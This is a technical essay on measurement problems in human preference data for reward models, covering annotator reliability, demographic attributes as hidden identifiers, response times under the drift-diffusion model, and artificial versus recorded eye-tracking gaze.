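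The last objection is cost. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job with 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. This is cheap enough to do routinely, but a company would learn more about the whole dataset than about individual annotators. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Even with 20, an annotator who is consistent 70% of the time could easily appear consistent 50% or 90% of the time. In PRISM, each person gave about 46 scores, so repeating 5% of them would yield only about two repeats per person.

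### Does filtering produce better models?

Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether removing or discounting inconsistent answers improves a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used its retest to justify dropping the "slightly better" judgments and predicted 72.8% of the remaining choices correctly. That accuracy applies only to strong preferences, and the comparison doesn't show how much the filter helped.

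*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing whether recorded choices measure preference. Its method assumes that every comparison has a true preference, which it estimates together with each annotator's reliability. It then gives more weight in training to comparisons on which the reliable annotators agree. Annotators are scored as reliable for agreeing with the inferred true preference, not for giving the same answer twice, so a person with unusual but stable tastes would get a low score.

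In tests with two language models, two datasets and three ways of training, the method raised 32 of 36 win rates on benchmarks where an AI judge compares the model's responses with an older model's. Of these increases, 15 were statistically significant. Simply removing the choices that annotators were least confident about had mixed results, raising one win rate from 43.7% to 45.2% but lowering another from 39.5% to 38.7%. So giving less weight to doubtful data can help, at least by the standards of an AI judge, which may share some of the annotators' biases.

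One of the two datasets doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues calculated "annotator reliability" for each rating's position in the list of ratings for a comparison, as if one person always gave the first rating, another the second, and so on. The method still improved most of the win rates on that dataset, by as much as 20 percentage points. They argue that the positions reflect systematic differences in how people rated. That may be true, but the scores can't measure the reliability of individual annotators.

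## What do models learn when they are told who the annotators are?

Researchers often condition models on annotators' age, gender, race and education because these are easy to ask about. If this information improves a model's predictions, the model may have learned how groups of people differ, or it may only be using a distinctive demographic description to identify an annotator whose habits it has already learned. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that helps to separate these explanations.

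### Two ways to split the same ratings

The study combined five existing datasets in which Americans rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The texts included tweets, Reddit comments, emails and chatbot conversations. Altogether, 2,614 annotators gave more than 147,000 ratings of 21,632 texts. Earlier researchers had reported significant demographic effects in all five tasks, so a model should have had a fair chance of finding some.

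Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B, a fairly small language model, to predict the rating that a particular annotator gave to a particular text. They gave it the same kind of output layer that many reward models have. They compared four inputs:

- the text alone
- the text and the annotator's attributes, such as "hispanic/latino, 40 to 44 years old, a woman, a college degree"
- the text and an arbitrary ID number for the annotator
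- the text, the ID and the attributes

They also split the data in two ways. In the split by text, the test texts were new, but the model had seen other ratings by the same annotators. In the split by annotator, the test annotators were new, but the model may have seen the texts. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the results.

| Added to the text | New texts, known annotators | New annotators |
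|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Small but consistent improvement | Almost no improvement |
| ID | Much larger improvement | Almost no improvement |
| ID and attributes | About the same as the ID alone | Almost no improvement |

They measured performance with macro-average F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives every possible rating equal weight, however rare it is. Scores ranged from roughly 0.2 to 0.5, so even the best models were far from perfect.

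An annotator ID such as 72 doesn't measure the annotator's values. It improves predictions only because the model learns how annotator 72 tends to rate things. The attributes could improve predictions in the same way. A researcher who split the data only by text would have found that attributes improve predictions in all five tasks, and might have concluded that the model had learned how demographic groups perceive texts.

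The third row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks. Each annotator has only one set of attributes, so anyone who knows the ID can in principle look them up. If $Y$ is the rating, $X$ is the text and $A$ is the attributes, then for an ideal predictor:

$$H(Y \mid X, \text{ID}, A) = H(Y \mid X, \text{ID})$$

Attributes would therefore add nothing beyond the ID, even if groups differed greatly. A real model with few ratings per person might still benefit from attributes, because it could use ratings from similar people. The result for new annotators is much more informative, because a model that had learned how groups differ should have done better on new members of the same groups.

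### How four attributes single out a person

In this invented example, six annotators label texts as offensive or not. The texts are all borderline, so their wording doesn't help predict the labels.

| Annotator | Age | Gender | Race | Education | Texts labeled offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50s | Woman | White | College degree | 20% |
| B | 50s | Woman | White | College degree | 50% |
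| C | 50s | Woman | White | College degree | 80% |
| D | 50s | Woman | Black | Graduate degree | 90% |
| E | 20s | Man | Black | College degree | 10% |
| F | 20s | Man | White | Graduate degree | 70% |

At least two people share every individual attribute, so no single column identifies anyone. But D, E and F each have a unique combination. A model that knows the attributes can learn that one combination goes with labeling 90% of texts offensive and another with 10%, without learning anything general about age, gender, race or education. A, B and C look identical to it, so the best it can do is predict their average. If the model always predicts the more likely label, its accuracy on new texts will be:

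| Input | A, B and C | D, E and F | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 50% | 57% | 53% |
| Text and attributes | 50% | 83% | 67% |
| Text and ID | 70% | 83% | 77% |

Attributes raise overall accuracy by 13 percentage points, but the whole gain comes from the three people they identify.

Unique combinations of attributes are common in real data too. With the 12 age bands that Orlikowski and colleagues used, their categories allow 1,440 combinations even without "unknown" answers, but only 261 people rated the tweets for intimacy. The researchers therefore compared annotators whose combination was unique with annotators who had one of the most common combinations. In the sentiment task, for example, 86 annotators were White women in their fifties with some college education or an associate's degree. Giving the model the attributes improved its predictions most for annotators with unique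 combinations, and brought no consistent or substantial gain for those with common ones. This matches the invented example and is hard to explain if the model mainly learned about groups.

Another possible explanation is that people with rare combinations may have had unusual experiences that affect how they rate texts. Orlikowski and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that nobody can test a unique combination on a new person, because its only member is in either the training set or the test set. They still think identification is more likely, because actual IDs helped so much. I think the results for common combinations also support identification, but researchers would have to recruit more people with the rare ones to be sure.

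Predictions for new annotators could also have failed to improve because the training data included too few people. In the intimacy task, the model trained on 8,703 ratings from only 182 people, and more ratings from the same people wouldn't have helped it learn much more about groups. This explanation is less convincing for the sentiment task, where the model trained on ratings from 1,036 people and attributes still hardly helped with new annotators.

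### Group averages and individual views

Demographic groups can still rate texts differently. In *Whose Preferences?*, Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people 20 pairs each of often toxic comments that were similar except for the group they mentioned. For each pair, people judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete only one of the comments. People with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds of answering "not unfair" as those with at least a bachelor's degree, a highly significant difference.

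But a highly significant difference between groups can be almost useless for predicting individuals. Suppose 40% of the more educated group's answers are "not unfair". An odds ratio of 0.79 then implies about 34.5% for the other group. In both groups, the best guess for any answer is "unfair", so knowing a person's education doesn't improve accuracy. If the groups are equally large, knowing it lowers the prediction loss by only 0.0016 nats.

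Lerner and colleagues also trained separate models on different groups' answers. Each model usually predicted its own group no better than the other models did. Some groups, such as people aged 38 and over, were easier to predict whichever group the model was trained on. Combining models for different groups with equal weight still gave better predictions for people at the intersections of those groups, perhaps because it kept the groups with the most ratings from dominating.

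Inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. In the invented table, White women in their fifties with a college degree label 50% of texts offensive on average, but this describes only B. The average is a sensible guess about a new member of the group if nothing else is known about her, but a researcher who treats it as her own view commits the fallacy.

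Some researchers want to predict the averages themselves. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues trained language models to predict the distribution of a whole subpopulation's answers to survey questions. A model could do this well and still predict any one member's answers poorly.

In an earlier experiment, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested whether group membership improves a model already fitted to individual annotators. They used 111,780 toxicity ratings from 5,002 people. Their basic model had a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they shuffled people among the groups at random, which kept the extra layers but made the groups meaningless.

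| F1 score (out of 100) | No group layers | Real groups | Shuffled groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.00 | 67.66 | 67.63 |
| Women | 62.23 | 62.25 | 62.41 |
| Non-binary people | 56.33 | 56.80 | 58.00 |

None of the differences were statistically significant for any group. Without the shuffled control, someone might have credited gender with the small increase for non-binary people, but shuffled groups did at least as well. Every model had already learned from each annotator's own ratings, so the experiment doesn't rule out that gender helps predict the ratings of an annotator the model hasn't seen.

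### Evidence that background does help

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) reports a much more favourable result from the same collection of toxicity ratings. The researchers trained a model to predict each person's rating of a comment on a scale from 0 to 4. Some versions also took as input the person's demographics, or their answers to a survey about their experiences with and opinions of online content.

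| Added to the text | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| ID | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and ID | 0.74 |

The drop in error from 0.88 to 0.69 is substantial, but some of it may come from the model recognizing individual annotators. Fleisig and colleagues split the data by comment, so the same annotators could appear in both training and testing. They also found that fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one person, so a full set of answers identified an annotator nearly as well as a name would.

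Adding the ID made predictions slightly worse in Fleisig and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't rule out that the description worked only as an identifier. The ID seems to have failed partly because of how the model received it. Fleisig and colleagues suggest that their language model made poor use of an arbitrary number, and Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, saw the same problem with similar models. On one dataset about emotions, adding the ID as plain text lowered a model's accuracy from 63.0% to 60.9%, but giving the model a trainable set of numbers for each annotator raised it to 70.0%. Another team that worked on Fleisig's dataset had an error of 0.81 with demographics and 0.61 when their model also had IDs.

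A smaller model supports their conclusion better. It used only a person's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem, but its error was also 0.79. On average, 31 annotators shared each combination of these answers. Group sizes varied so much (with a standard deviation of 142) that a typical annotator shared a combination with several hundred others. Groups that large can't identify many individuals, so most of this gain probably reflects real differences between kinds of people.

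I would still be careful with the exact size of the gain. When Fleisig and colleagues added single facts about the annotators, such as gender or education, the error often rose to about 1.0, from 0.88 with text alone. A useless fact shouldn't raise the error that much, so the training may have been unstable. The most helpful single fact was the annotators' opinion about toxic posts, which is an attitude towards what they were rating, not a demographic attribute.

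Jaggi, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree*, replaced annotators' real demographics with guesses based on survey answers and past ratings, which the rating models already had as inputs. At best, the guesses were right 47% of the time for race and 63% for gender, and for some attributes they were close to random.

| Model | Survey and past ratings | Plus guessed demographics | Plus real demographics |
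|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Smaller embedding model | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Larger embedding model | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

For the first three models, even the real demographics lowered the error by only 0.01. Guessed demographics lowered the larger embedding model's error by 0.03, although they contained no information that the model didn't already have. The guesses may have put the existing information into a more usable form, or the improvement may be noise, since adding survey answers to past ratings had raised this model's error by the same amount. Real demographics helped it more, so they may contain something useful that the survey and past ratings miss.

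### Preference models and new people

According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), personalised reward models, which predict users' chatbot preferences, generally rely on persistent user IDs or past interactions. Their accuracy on existing users therefore doesn't show that they have learned anything about kinds of people.

When Sorensen and colleagues gave their models the demographics of new people, predictions generally improved by a small and statistically insignificant amount. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where the demographics included political affiliation. We would expect this if demographics help mainly when they are closely related to the question. Value profiles predicted better than demographics in every other dataset that had both, but they had the advantage of drawing on the new person's own ratings.

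A personalised model also has to predict better than one given no information about the person. *PEBS* (2026) trained a reward model on the pooled choices of 1,113 participants in PRISM, the dataset of conversations with chatbots. The model correctly predicted 64.0% of the choices of 278 other participants without any information about who they were, so a persona that gave 64% accuracy on the same people would have added no predictive power.

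The most realistic test so far brought the original participants back. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, recruited 530 of them two years later to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary Llama model
- a Llama model with a description of the participant in its prompt
- a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences
- a model trained on the same preferences that also had a learned set of numbers for each participant

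People preferred both trained models to the other two, but the personalised one was only marginally better than the pooled one. For the model with a description, Kirk and colleagues randomly used either demographics alone or demographics plus a summary of the person's past preferences, which made very little difference. People's preferences may have changed in two years, which would make any personalisation look worse. Still, most of the benefit evidently came from learning what people in general like.

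These participants were new to the conversations, but the personalised model had already trained on their earlier ratings. For someone it hasn't trained on, the model has to use a generic set of numbers that represents preferences common to everyone, so it treats all new users alike. People are unlikely to mistake its learned numbers for a theory of what different groups want. A written persona is easier to mistake for one because it appears to apply to anyone who fits the description.

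Personas can also change a chatbot's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the person. *UXBench Pro* (2026) compares responses written with and without a user profile. The match between profile and user explained 66% of the effect of adding a profile for users who gave expressive feedback, but only 34% for users who gave almost none. Most of the chatbots wrote shorter responses when they had a profile, and those that shortened them most tended to lose the most favour. Comparing responses with and without a profile therefore partly compares their lengths.

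Testing on new people doesn't help if the people are simulated from the signal. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate 1,500 PRISM participants from their recorded attributes and choose between responses on their behalf, producing about 110,000 choices. The researchers properly separated both users and response pairs between training and testing. But because the attributes caused the simulated choices, GPT-4o's stereotypes would be enough to make the attributes predict the choices of new simulated users, even if the attributes predicted nothing about the real participants.

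### When a demographic proxy is called "values"

Suppose a company has a language model turn each annotator's age, gender, race and education into a short paragraph headed "values". The paragraph contains no information about the annotator beyond those four attributes, but it improves predictions of how the same annotators will label new texts. The company concludes that its chatbot can now adapt to people's values.

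If the model learned from the six annotators in the invented table, a new user, G, who is a Black man in his twenties with a college degree, will get the same paragraph as E. Because E found almost nothing offensive, the model will predict the same for G, and the company will be treating E's habits as G's values. If G finds 60% of texts offensive, the model will be right about him 40% of the time, while a model given only the text would have been right 60% of the time.

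With more annotators, the paragraph would reflect a group average instead of one person's view, but G might not share that average view either. Fleisig and colleagues warn against treating a group as if all its members agreed. Calling the average "values" makes this mistake harder to notice, because it suggests that the company has found out what G cares about. The average may also come from how the company recruited people rather than from the group's opinions, as with the PRISM participants whose education almost coincided with their recruitment wave.

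The label could also mislead people who check the system for discrimination. They might confirm that the model has no column for race, then approve a column for values that was made from race. Survey answers can also reveal race, though less obviously. Jaggi and colleagues predicted both race and gender from them.

A user who disagrees with the profile may have no good way to correct it. G can tell the company that he cares about offensive language, but that won't change his age, race or education, or a paragraph written from them. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment were more favourable to systems that ask people for their preferences or judgments than to systems that infer them from demographics, chat history or psychological profiles. Asking G directly would give the company evidence about him, though it might still measure his values badly.

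## Do response times and eye movements measure strength of preference?

A company can collect signals while an annotator is choosing, by timing each decision and using an eye tracker to record where the annotator looks. These signals seem more promising than age or education because psychologists have a mathematical theory of how strength of preference affects the speed of a decision. But the theory is about the time people spend deciding, and measured response times also include the time they spend reading.

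### How strength affects speed

The drift-diffusion model treats a decision as a gradual accumulation of evidence. When a person compares two options, the evidence starts at zero and changes like this:

$$E(\tau) = v\tau + W(\tau)$$

- $\tau$ is the time since the person began deciding.
- $v$ is the drift, the average rate at which evidence accumulates. It is positive if the person prefers the first option and negative if they prefer the second, and its size is the strength of the preference.
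- $W(\tau)$ is random noise whose variance grows by one unit per second.

The person chooses the first option if the evidence reaches $+a$ and the second if it reaches $-a$. A more cautious person has a larger $a$ and so waits for more evidence. If $C$ is the choice, coded as $+1$ or $-1$, and $T$ is the decision time, then:

$$P(C = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] = \tanh(av) \qquad \mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

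The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of $2av$. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time gives a very simple result:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[T]} = \frac{v}{a}$$

Fast, consistent choices therefore indicate a strong preference. With $a = 1$, the model predicts:

| Drift $v$ | Chooses the preferred option | Mean decision time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
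| 0 | 50% (no preference) | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Decision times are most useful in the last two rows. A person with a drift of 2 and a person with a drift of 4 will both choose the same option almost every time, so their choices hardly reveal whose preference is stronger. But the person with a drift of 4 takes half as long to choose. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. How quickly a customer skips a product might show how much they dislike it, which the skip alone doesn't.

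### When reading takes longer than deciding

In the row with a drift of 0.5, the mean choice is 0.462 and the mean decision time is 0.924 seconds, so the estimate of $v/a$ is $0.462/0.924 = 0.5$, which is correct. If the person also needs 0.924 seconds to read the options, the average recorded time rises to 1.848 seconds and the estimate falls to 0.25. The preference hasn't changed, and the person still chooses the same option 73% of the time, but the added reading time makes the preference look half as strong.

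Chatbot responses take much longer than a second to read. Suppose one pair of responses has a drift of 0.5 and takes 20 seconds to read, while another has a drift of 2 and takes 50 seconds. The estimates are $0.462/20.924 = 0.022$ and $0.964/50.482 = 0.019$, so the much stronger preference looks slightly weaker.

Psychologists use the term "non-decision time" for the time a person spends on everything except deciding, and they often assume that it is constant for each person. This assumption is reasonable for a choice between two snacks. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) acknowledge that non-decision time may depend on the text in language tasks.

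Caution causes a similar problem. If a person with a drift of 0.5 is more cautious, with a barrier of 2 instead of 1, the mean decision time rises to 3.05 seconds and the estimate of $v/a$ falls to 0.25. The person also chooses the preferred option more often, 88% of the time instead of 73%. Cautious people therefore seem to have weaker preferences if we use the ratio and stronger ones if we use only their choices.

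With many repeated choices between the same two options, a researcher could separate caution from strength. The choices give an estimate of $2av$ and the ratio gives $v/a$, so multiplying them gives $2v^2$, which doesn't depend on $a$. For the cautious person, the product is $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$, so $v^2 = 0.25$ and $v = 0.5$, which is the correct drift. But large chatbot datasets rarely repeat a comparison often enough for this.

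### Simulated people and real ones

Several teams have used the drift-diffusion model to learn preferences from fewer choices, but mostly with simulated response times. Li, Zhang and colleagues started with three datasets of human choices and response times. In one, 42 people chose between gambles with food as the prize, and in another, 31 people chose snacks. They fitted the model to each person's data, then used the fitted models to simulate new choices and times. An algorithm that used both found the best option more reliably than one that used only choices.

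The human data made the simulated people more realistic, but the test didn't use any human choices or response times. The simulation generated response times from the strength of preference, so they were certain to contain information about it. The result shows that the algorithm can extract this information when the drift-diffusion model is true.

Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested their method without subtracting the non-decision time, and it did about as well. However, their estimates of non-decision time for the food gambles averaged only 0.75 seconds, and their simulation kept it constant for each person. The test doesn't show how well the method would work if reading took 20 seconds for one pair and 50 for another.

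Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to more complex reward models. They designed their loss function so that small errors in the expected response time barely affect the learned rewards. In one simulation with 2,000 comparisons, it reduced the mean squared error of the rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when the barrier was 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was 2.5. They also tested it on Pick-a-Pic, a large dataset of AI-generated images, but simulated both the choices and the times, using an existing model's scores as the true rewards. Their guarantee about non-decision time covers small errors, so it gives little reason to trust the method on long texts.

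Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, did use recorded human times, from the same 42 people who chose between food gambles. They trained GPT-2, a small language model, to infer the preferences of a group of people from a few examples of their choices. These are its accuracies for people it hadn't trained on:

| Examples from the new people | Choices only | Choices and times |
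|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

This suggests that people's response times help predict their food choices. But adding the times also changed the training method. The model without times learned to predict choices, while the model with times learned to predict each choice divided by its response time, using a different loss function. Sun and colleagues didn't test a version with shuffled times, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the times. In their simulated data, the new method raised a simpler model's accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 78.3% to 89.1%, but lowered its accuracy on familiar kinds from 93.6% to 87.8%.

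### Ranking choices by speed

A reward model can also use the order of the response times without converting seconds into strength. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, propose a method of this kind:

1. Divide the comparisons into groups called strata, for example one for each annotator.
2. Within each stratum, rank the comparisons from the fastest choice to the slowest.
3. Add an imaginary item with a score of zero to the end of the ranking.
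4. Train the reward model to make these rankings probable, using the difference between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses as the strength of each preference.

Suppose an annotator made one choice in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. The reward model gives the chosen response a lead of 1.7 in the first comparison and 0.5 in the second. The probability of the correct ranking is the chance of picking the faster choice first from all three items, times the chance of picking the slower choice next:

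$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7} + e^{0.5} + 1} \times \frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5} + 1} = 0.674 \times 0.622 = 0.42$$

The 1 in each denominator is $e^0$, from the imaginary item. The loss is $-\ln 0.42 = 0.87$. If the leads were swapped, the loss would be 1.76, so training favors larger leads for faster choices. The imaginary item also pushes the lead of every chosen response toward being positive. If a stratum contains only one comparison, the formula reduces to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

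Ranking within strata removes some confounds. An annotator's ranking stays the same if they do everything at half speed, or if their internet connection adds two seconds to every choice. Their caution, in the drift-diffusion model's sense, doesn't matter either as long as it stays constant. But a long text can still move a comparison down its annotator's ranking, unless the strata also separate texts by length.

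Kaufmann and colleagues also propose a way to check whether a model has learned strength as well as direction. Their Pearson Distance Correlation takes random pairs of items and correlates the true distance between their values with the distance the model predicts:

$$\text{PDC} = \text{Corr}\big(|u(X) - u(X')|,\ |\hat{u}(X) - \hat{u}(X')|\big)$$

Here $u$ is the true value of an item to the person and $\hat{u}$ is the model's estimate. Suppose three items have true values of 0, 1 and 3, and a model estimates them as 0, 2 and 3. The model predicts every choice correctly, but the true distances between the three pairs are 1, 2 and 3, while the predicted distances are 2, 1 and 3. The correlation between the true and predicted distances is 0.5. A model that reversed the sign of every true value would get a correlation of 1 while predicting every choice wrongly, so researchers need to report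 accuracy as well.

This is a much more direct test of the construct than predictive gain. The difficulty is that it requires the true values, which researchers normally know only in simulations. (Kaufmann and colleagues suggest an approximation for real data.)

In simulations, ResponseRank matched the standard model's performance with 61% to 83% of the data. The simulations generated the data in three ways, one based on the drift-diffusion model, and gave each stratum its own random speed. A method that estimated strength from response times without adjusting for these differences in speed did worse than one that ignored the times. Putting everyone in a single stratum removed most of ResponseRank's advantage.

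They also trained ResponseRank on shuffled times, which kept the training method the same but broke the link between each choice and its time. Performance fell considerably, so the improvement depended on the times and not on the ranking loss alone. But the times were simulated to depend on preference strength, so the control couldn't show whether human response times measure it.

### ResponseRank on real chatbot comparisons

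Kaufmann and colleagues then tried the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot responses, with four judgments of each comparison. They tested the reward models on new MultiPref comparisons and on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark. They used four different signals to rank the comparisons:

| Signal | Result |
|---|---|
| Recorded response time | Performed poorly |
| Stated strength ("slight" or "clear") | 0.6 points better than the standard model on RewardBench 2, not statistically significant |
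| Agreement among the four annotators | Better on both tests, by 3.0 points on RewardBench 2 |
| Random order | Better than the standard model on MultiPref, but not on RewardBench 2 |

So the signal that gave the method its name didn't work on real data, even though the researchers had grouped comparisons by annotator and text length. They suggest that MultiPref's annotation process may explain this, because annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and give reasons, which lengthened the recorded times. This explanation is plausible but remains to be tested on a dataset with simpler instructions.

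The random order contained no information about strength, but it still improved predictions of new MultiPref choices. The standard model had trained for three passes through the data and did better on MultiPref when it stopped after two, which suggests that it had started to overfit. The ranking loss seems to have reduced this overfitting whatever the order of the comparisons. If Kaufmann and colleagues had tested only a meaningful signal, and only on MultiPref, they could easily have credited the signal with the gain that came from reduced overfitting.

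Using agreement, ResponseRank matched the standard model's RewardBench 2 score with about 30% fewer comparisons. But agreement describes a group and doesn't directly measure how strongly any one person feels. Four people might all choose the response without a typing error while caring very little about the error. Agreement also adds other people's choices on the same comparison, so it gives the model more information about the criterion itself.

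### Gaze that nobody recorded

Where people look might reveal what influences their choices, but eye tracking is expensive and most preference datasets don't include it. GazeReward, a 2025 method, therefore uses predicted gaze. *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains how GazeReward works and extends it. A separate model, trained on recordings of people reading, takes the prompt and response and estimates how long a reader would look at each word or part of a word. The reward model receives these estimates along with the text and learns from preferences in the usual way.

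The annotators who chose between the responses never had their eyes tracked. If $X$ is the prompt and both responses, the artificial gaze is $Z = g(X)$, where $g$ is the gaze generator. Anyone who knows the text can calculate $Z$, so learning $Z$ doesn't reduce the remaining uncertainty about the choice:

$$I(Y; Z \mid X) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, g(X)) = H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X) = 0$$

An ideal predictor would therefore gain nothing from artificial gaze. If a real reward model improves, there are three possible sources of the gain:

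- **Training.** The extra input may make training more stable or reduce overfitting.
- **Architecture.** The extra layers that process the gaze may be useful whatever their input.
- **Transferred knowledge.** The generator may have learned something general about reading, such as which words people find difficult, that the reward model would otherwise need more preference data to learn.

Transferred knowledge is the most interesting of these, and it could justify using the method. But it would be knowledge about readers in general, not a measurement of what a particular annotator looked at.

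### How a redundant input can help

Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information can be positive even here. For a family of models $\mathcal{V}$, the remaining uncertainty is the lowest loss that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \min_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[-\ln f(Y \mid X)]$$

The usable information that $Z$ adds is the amount by which $Z$ lowers this minimum:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y \mid X) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X, Z)$$

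For example, suppose a person likes long answers to difficult questions and short answers to easy ones:

| Question | Answer | Length suits the question? | Person likes it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | Long | Yes | Yes |
| Difficult | Short | No | No |
| Easy | Long | No | No |
| Easy | Short | Yes | Yes |

If the four cases are equally common, a model that weights difficulty and length separately and adds them can do no better than guess, for a loss of 0.693, because the person likes half the long answers, half the short ones, and half the answers to each kind of question. Adding the third column lets the model predict every case, so the loss can fall to almost zero. The column adds 0.693 nats of usable information but no ordinary information, because it can be worked out from the first two columns.

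A large language model is far more flexible than this, and could probably learn to reproduce most of a gaze generator's output. But it learns from a limited number of preferences, and training may not find the best model in the family. Artificial gaze could help by making a useful pattern easier to find. The gain would then show that the generator's output helped that model learn from that amount of data, and it might disappear with a larger model or more data.

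### Does a more human-like gaze help?

People reading English typically take in about 3 or 4 letters to the left of the word they are looking at and 14 or 15 to the right. Lee and colleagues imitated this by spreading each estimated reading time over nearby words. The reward model learned how far to spread it in each direction while training on preferences.

They trained each model six times with different random seeds, and the table gives the average accuracy and standard deviation across the runs. They included gaze either by attaching it to the text as a separate sequence or by adding it to the numbers that represent each word.

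| Dataset and model | Gaze input | Original gaze | Spread-out gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Attached | 68.38% ± 3.88 | 74.73% ± 1.55 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | Attached | 69.23% ± 4.92 | 74.81% ± 1.32 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B Instruct | Added | 70.30% ± 1.25 | 71.89% ± 1.22 |
| OASST1, Llama 3 8B | Added | 69.27% ± 0.81 | 71.17% ± 1.21 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3 8B | Attached | 59.48% ± 3.66 | 62.64% ± 1.68 |
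| UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B | Attached | 65.65% ± 2.12 | 74.20% ± 0.46 |

Accuracy rose in every setting, by 1.6 to 8.6 percentage points. But both columns are for models with artificial gaze, so the table shows only the benefit of spreading the gaze out. Lee and colleagues didn't include a model without gaze, so their results don't show whether 74.73% is better than the same model would have achieved from the text alone.

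On OASST1, the largest gains came where the original method was least stable. Its accuracy varied by several points between runs when the gaze was attached, but much less when it was added. Lee and colleagues suggest that long reading times on isolated words made training sensitive to noise, and that spreading those times out reduced this sensitivity. If so, much of the gain came from easier training, and smoothing might also have helped a feature with no connection to human attention.

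They did test several other ways of spreading the gaze, using OASST1 and Llama 3 8B:

| How the gaze was spread | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 69.23% ± 4.92 |
| Evenly, over one position to the left and four to the right | 70.18% ± 1.15 |
| Fixed curve, four times wider on the right | 71.46% ± 2.28 |
| Learned curve, equally wide on both sides | 74.19% ± 1.86 |
| Learned curve, with a separate width for each side | 74.81% ± 1.32 |

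The symmetric curve, which lacks the asymmetry of human reading, achieved about 90% of the full gain. The remaining 0.62 points are well within the variation between runs, and Lee and colleagues agree that asymmetry can't explain the whole improvement. They didn't test shuffled gaze, which would have shown whether it mattered which words had the long reading times.

They also interpret the learned curve cognitively. On OASST1 and UltraFeedback, it was wider on the right on average, as in human reading. The OASST1 curve had a rank correlation of 0.91 with OB1-reader, a model that simulates how people distribute attention while reading. They conclude that the curve may reflect some properties of human attention but does not directly estimate it.

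In principle, the shape of the curve is better evidence about the construct than the gain in accuracy, because it is a separate prediction that could have failed. But it failed on HelpSteer2, where the curve was wider on the left. A symmetric curve also had a correlation of 0.90 with OB1-reader. The ratings in UltraFeedback come from an AI model, not from people whose attention the curve might reflect, yet UltraFeedback gave the largest gain and a curve that was wider on the right. That shape may come from the text, the gaze generator or the way language models process words from left to right.

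### Recording real eye movements

Real gaze can contain information about people's choices that isn't in $X$, because two people can look at the same options in different ways. For *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eyes of 24 people as they read and compared pairs of chatbot responses from OASST1. Participants spent slightly longer per word on the rejected responses than on the preferred ones, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

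The researchers also generated artificial gaze for the same responses. It showed a smaller difference in total reading time, of 0.12 standard deviations. For responses on which the readers had agreed, real gaze still showed significant differences in all three measures, but artificial gaze showed none. So the generator missed some of what happened when people actually read the responses. (It was a different generator from the one that Lee and colleagues used.)

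However, Lopez-Cardona and colleagues took the labels "preferred" and "rejected" from the original dataset, not from the 24 readers. The results therefore show how people read responses that other people had liked or disliked. The preferred responses also had more and longer words, so some of the difference in gaze may reflect differences in the text.

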